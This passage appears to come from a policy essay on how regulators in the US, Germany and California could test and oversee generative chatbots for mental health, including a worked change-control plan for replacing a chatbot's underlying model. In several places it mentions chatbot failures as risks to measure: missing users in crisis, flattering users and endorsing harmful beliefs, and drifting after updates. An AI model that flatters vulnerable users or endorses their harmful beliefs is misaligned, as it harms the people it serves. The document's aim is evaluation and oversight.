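The panel discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. In the minutes, members support "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports only that waitlists "may not be ideal". Neither document names a replacement. The Peterson Health Technology Institute had judged self-guided apps effective for people with untreated mild or moderate depression. John Torous, the psychiatrist who had asked what Rejoyn's active ingredient was, questioned the institute's Caroline Pearson about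 this finding because he was concerned that many of the underlying studies had used waitlists or other inactive controls. Pearson agreed that the concern was valid and offered to share the results separately for each type of control.

Members also wanted trials to measure how well people function in daily life and how often the chatbot fails to notice that someone is in danger. After launch, the company should watch for overuse and for drift, a change in the product's performance over time. Patients and clinicians should have a clear way to report harm.

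The panel saw much greater risk in selling such a chatbot without a prescription, and the greatest in one that diagnoses and treats several conditions by itself. Discussing these versions, members called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period (FDA's summary). None of the trials in the preceding sections comes close to that standard for a generative chatbot. Independent economists tested Mindsurf and followed women for six months, but their control group was a waitlist.

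### Low risk, or untested

Thomas Hull, a psychologist, spoke for Slingshot AI, which makes the wellbeing app Ash. He argued that people turn to generative AI because they can't get care, that a well-designed product can help them at low risk, and that existing FDA rules already address the main dangers of wellness tools. He asked the panel to affirm this and to avoid overly prescriptive new rules. When Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull said the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. That advice is of little use to the people he described, who can't get professional care.

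Hull is right that strict rules only for specialised products could push people towards general chatbots, which nobody has to test either. But the wellness policy sorts products by their claims and by mostly physical hazards, so meeting it is little evidence about the risks of a conversation. To show that the risk is low, Slingshot would need data on how many Ash users get worse, compared with similar people who don't use it.

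In *Testimony to FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Abrams (2025), speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen, called for large randomised trials with robust comparators for chatbots that treat serious illness. He also wanted the FDA to put these chatbots in its highest risk class by default and, before authorising them, to examine how their replies change over time. He urged Congress to fund the reviewers directly, because an agency that depends on fees from companies may come to favour them.

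Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, objected to the boundary between wellness apps and treatment apps. She argued that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so the same person may use both kinds of app in the same week. She wanted randomised trials and thought that 510(k) clearance was the wrong route. She also said that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible. This complicates her own proposal because, if she is right, a trial requirement would either keep these products off the market or force companies to stop updating them. Supporters of strict rules may accept either outcome for a chatbot that treats major depression, but both would be hard to justify for an app that suggests breathing exercises.

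Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the panel that models change so fast that developers must keep testing their own products, while the FDA audits how they do it. Financial regulators treat company accounts this way, and auditing would cost the agency far less than repeating every test. But developers would still choose the outcomes and decide what to report, the stages where bias entered drug trials. An audit could limit that bias only if the auditors saw the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

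Two speakers from MIT, Dr Celi and Mr Hilel, suggested a partial remedy. The FDA would require companies to give independent researchers a technical connection to the chatbot so they could simulate people in crisis and check its replies. Researchers could then test each new version without any patient data, but these tests wouldn't show whether real users became less lonely.

### A change-control plan, step by step

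The FDA already has a procedure for products that change, called a predetermined change-control plan. The plan lists future changes to a device and the tests that each must pass. The FDA approves the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. Moen dates the final guidance on these plans to August 2025. The FDA hasn't authorised any generative chatbot for mental health.

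Suppose the FDA has authorised a chatbot to treat mild depression, and the chatbot runs on a supplier's model A. The supplier then announces that it will shut down model A in 13 weeks, roughly the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, and recommends model B.

1. In its original application, the company described the change. It may replace the underlying model, but the exercises, the intended users and the claim must stay the same.
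2. It listed what could go wrong with a new model, such as missed crises, flattery and weaker benefits, and wrote a test and a pass mark for each.
3. The FDA reviewed the plan together with the results of the company's trial and approved both.
4. When the supplier's notice arrives, the company puts model B into the complete chatbot, with its prompts and filters, and runs the tests.
5. If model B passes them all, the company releases it, updates the label, tells users and keeps monitoring. If it fails any of them, the company can't release it under the plan.

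| Test | Pass mark | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scripted conversations with a person in crisis, judged by outside clinicians | At most 11 missed crises, which keeps the upper end of the 95% interval below 2% | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 scripted conversations in which the user states a false or harmful belief | Model B endorses the belief no more often than model A did | The same 2 weeks |
| Model B's replies to real messages, which users never see | Clinicians find no more unsafe replies than with model A | 2 weeks |
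| Randomised comparison of the two models, with 1,570 people per group finishing | Depression is not worse by 0.10 standard deviations or more | 6 weeks |

Suppose model B misses nine crises, which is a pass, but endorses harmful beliefs in 11% of the conversations, compared with 6% for model A. If the company rewrites its prompts and tries again, it needs a new set of conversations, or it will be tuning the prompts to the test. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because repeated attempts create the same multiplicity problem as multiple outcomes.

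The tests take ten weeks if thousands of users agree to take part straight away, so the company has three weeks for everything else. If model B keeps failing, the company can't keep using model A, as a pacemaker manufacturer could keep its old software, because the supplier is about to switch model A off. The company's plan therefore needs a fallback, such as a model it can run itself or a version with prewritten replies like the original Woebot's.

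A real plan might leave out the randomised comparison, which is the most expensive test and the only one that measures whether patients still benefit. The FDA doesn't prescribe particular tests in its briefing paper. It asks how specific the listed changes are, what limits apply to automatic updates, how the company will track performance, and how the company will tell people about changes and failures.

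### Changes that nobody listed

A company can plan only for changes it knows about. If a supplier alters a model by accident, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's thinking time, a device maker gets no announcement and will notice the change only if it regularly reruns tests that cover what changed.

The tests cover only the harms that people have thought of. A plan written in 2024 might well have omitted a test for flattery, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. Such plans also can't control what people use a chatbot for. If patients start to treat a depression chatbot as a partner, the company has made no change that it would need to test.

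Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) lists several unanswered questions, including how specific a plan can be when a product adapts unpredictably. It also reports the committee's worry that companies might use FDA approval to defend against lawsuits while their chatbots change in ways the agency never reviewed. Abrams made the same point at the meeting. The issue doesn't arise for a wellbeing app, because its maker can replace the model overnight without anyone's permission.

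### The agency's next steps

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for opinions in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no rules. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the evidence a company needs would depend on how independently its software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA would assess the software somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safety and then a check in realistic conditions. That check "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

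Some of the paper's other ideas are stricter. Innolitics reports that the agency would judge whole conversations, because a chatbot can start by giving information and drift into telling someone what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such a reply count as less directive. If that reasoning applied to wellness apps, it would weaken Hull's reliance on notices. The agency also asks what should happen when the supplier rather than the device maker changes the underlying model.

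The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a trial before launch tests one fixed version, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring without a comparison group can't show that a chatbot works. Lenz adds that the device centre has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them.

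Comments closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds. In August, MedTech Dive had noted that patient groups wanted broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

The FDA has begun to test the trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer devices without premarket authorisation to patients in a new Medicare payment programme if they collect and report data on the results. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Patients must be told that the device is part of a pilot and must give extra consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

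Two of the first four companies in the FDA's pilot work in mental health. SonderMind plans an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication (Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, overseen by a clinician. Limbic hopes the data will support a later application to the FDA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. In the pilot, patients use the product before the evidence comes in, whereas drug regulation requires evidence first. The FDA's announcement mentions no comparison group.

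On 20 November 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but GAO cautions that this doesn't guarantee authorisation. The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September, according to Moen. The FDA has authorised related products, including Motivista, a non-generative app for symptoms of schizophrenia, cleared in July 2026. According to Innolitics, it has also cleared UpDoc, a narrow device outside mental health that uses a language model for the conversation but a fixed protocol for the decisions.

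Moen reports that the FDA lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as under construction, with no publication date. The guidance will apply only to devices, so Flourish and Replika could continue as before if their makers avoid medical claims.

### Evidence for payment in Germany, reports in California

Germany gives companies a financial reason to run a trial. Since 2020 its Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has kept a directory of health apps (DiGA) that doctors can prescribe and public insurers must pay for. To keep an app in the directory permanently, a company must submit a comparative study showing that patients do better with the app than without it. It must also register the study and publish the results within a year of finishing it. The comparison group may receive no treatment, and many applicants have used a waitlist.

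A company can list an app in the directory provisionally for a year, sometimes two, while it completes the study. Some apps reach patients before the study is finished, as in the American pilot, but the German scheme sets a deadline and requires a comparison group. The institute has removed apps whose makers didn't provide the required evidence. Companies must also report significant changes to an app, and the institute then decides whether it can stay listed. Replacing the model behind a chatbot would probably count as a significant change if it could affect the benefit shown in the study.

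The scheme has a gap for wellbeing apps. Only medical devices can join, and companies have to run the study only if they want insurers' money. A company that sells directly to consumers, such as one offering a companion chatbot by subscription, can skip the study.

California regulates those products directly. Its companion chatbot law, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. That definition depends on what the chatbot can do, whereas the FDA looks at what its maker intends, so the law could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service and some other uses.

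Under the law as signed, companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure for handling messages about suicide and publish it. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Brooke Trainum, who spoke for psychiatrists, told the FDA's panel that people often ignore frequent alerts, so these reminders may do little. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

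The law doesn't require a trial, and the referral count can't replace one. A company will report more referrals if it has more users or if its software is better at recognising a crisis. If two companies each have a million users, 1,000 of them in crisis, and one detects 900 cases while the other detects 300, the first will report three times as many referrals and look worse, even though its chatbot is safer. To interpret the counts, the state would also need to know how many users each company had and how many crises its software missed.

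State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with these chatbots comes from short studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress could fund long-term research. Public money could pay for trials that companies aren't required to run, but researchers would still need a company's cooperation to obtain usage records or keep one version of its chatbot available until the trial ends.
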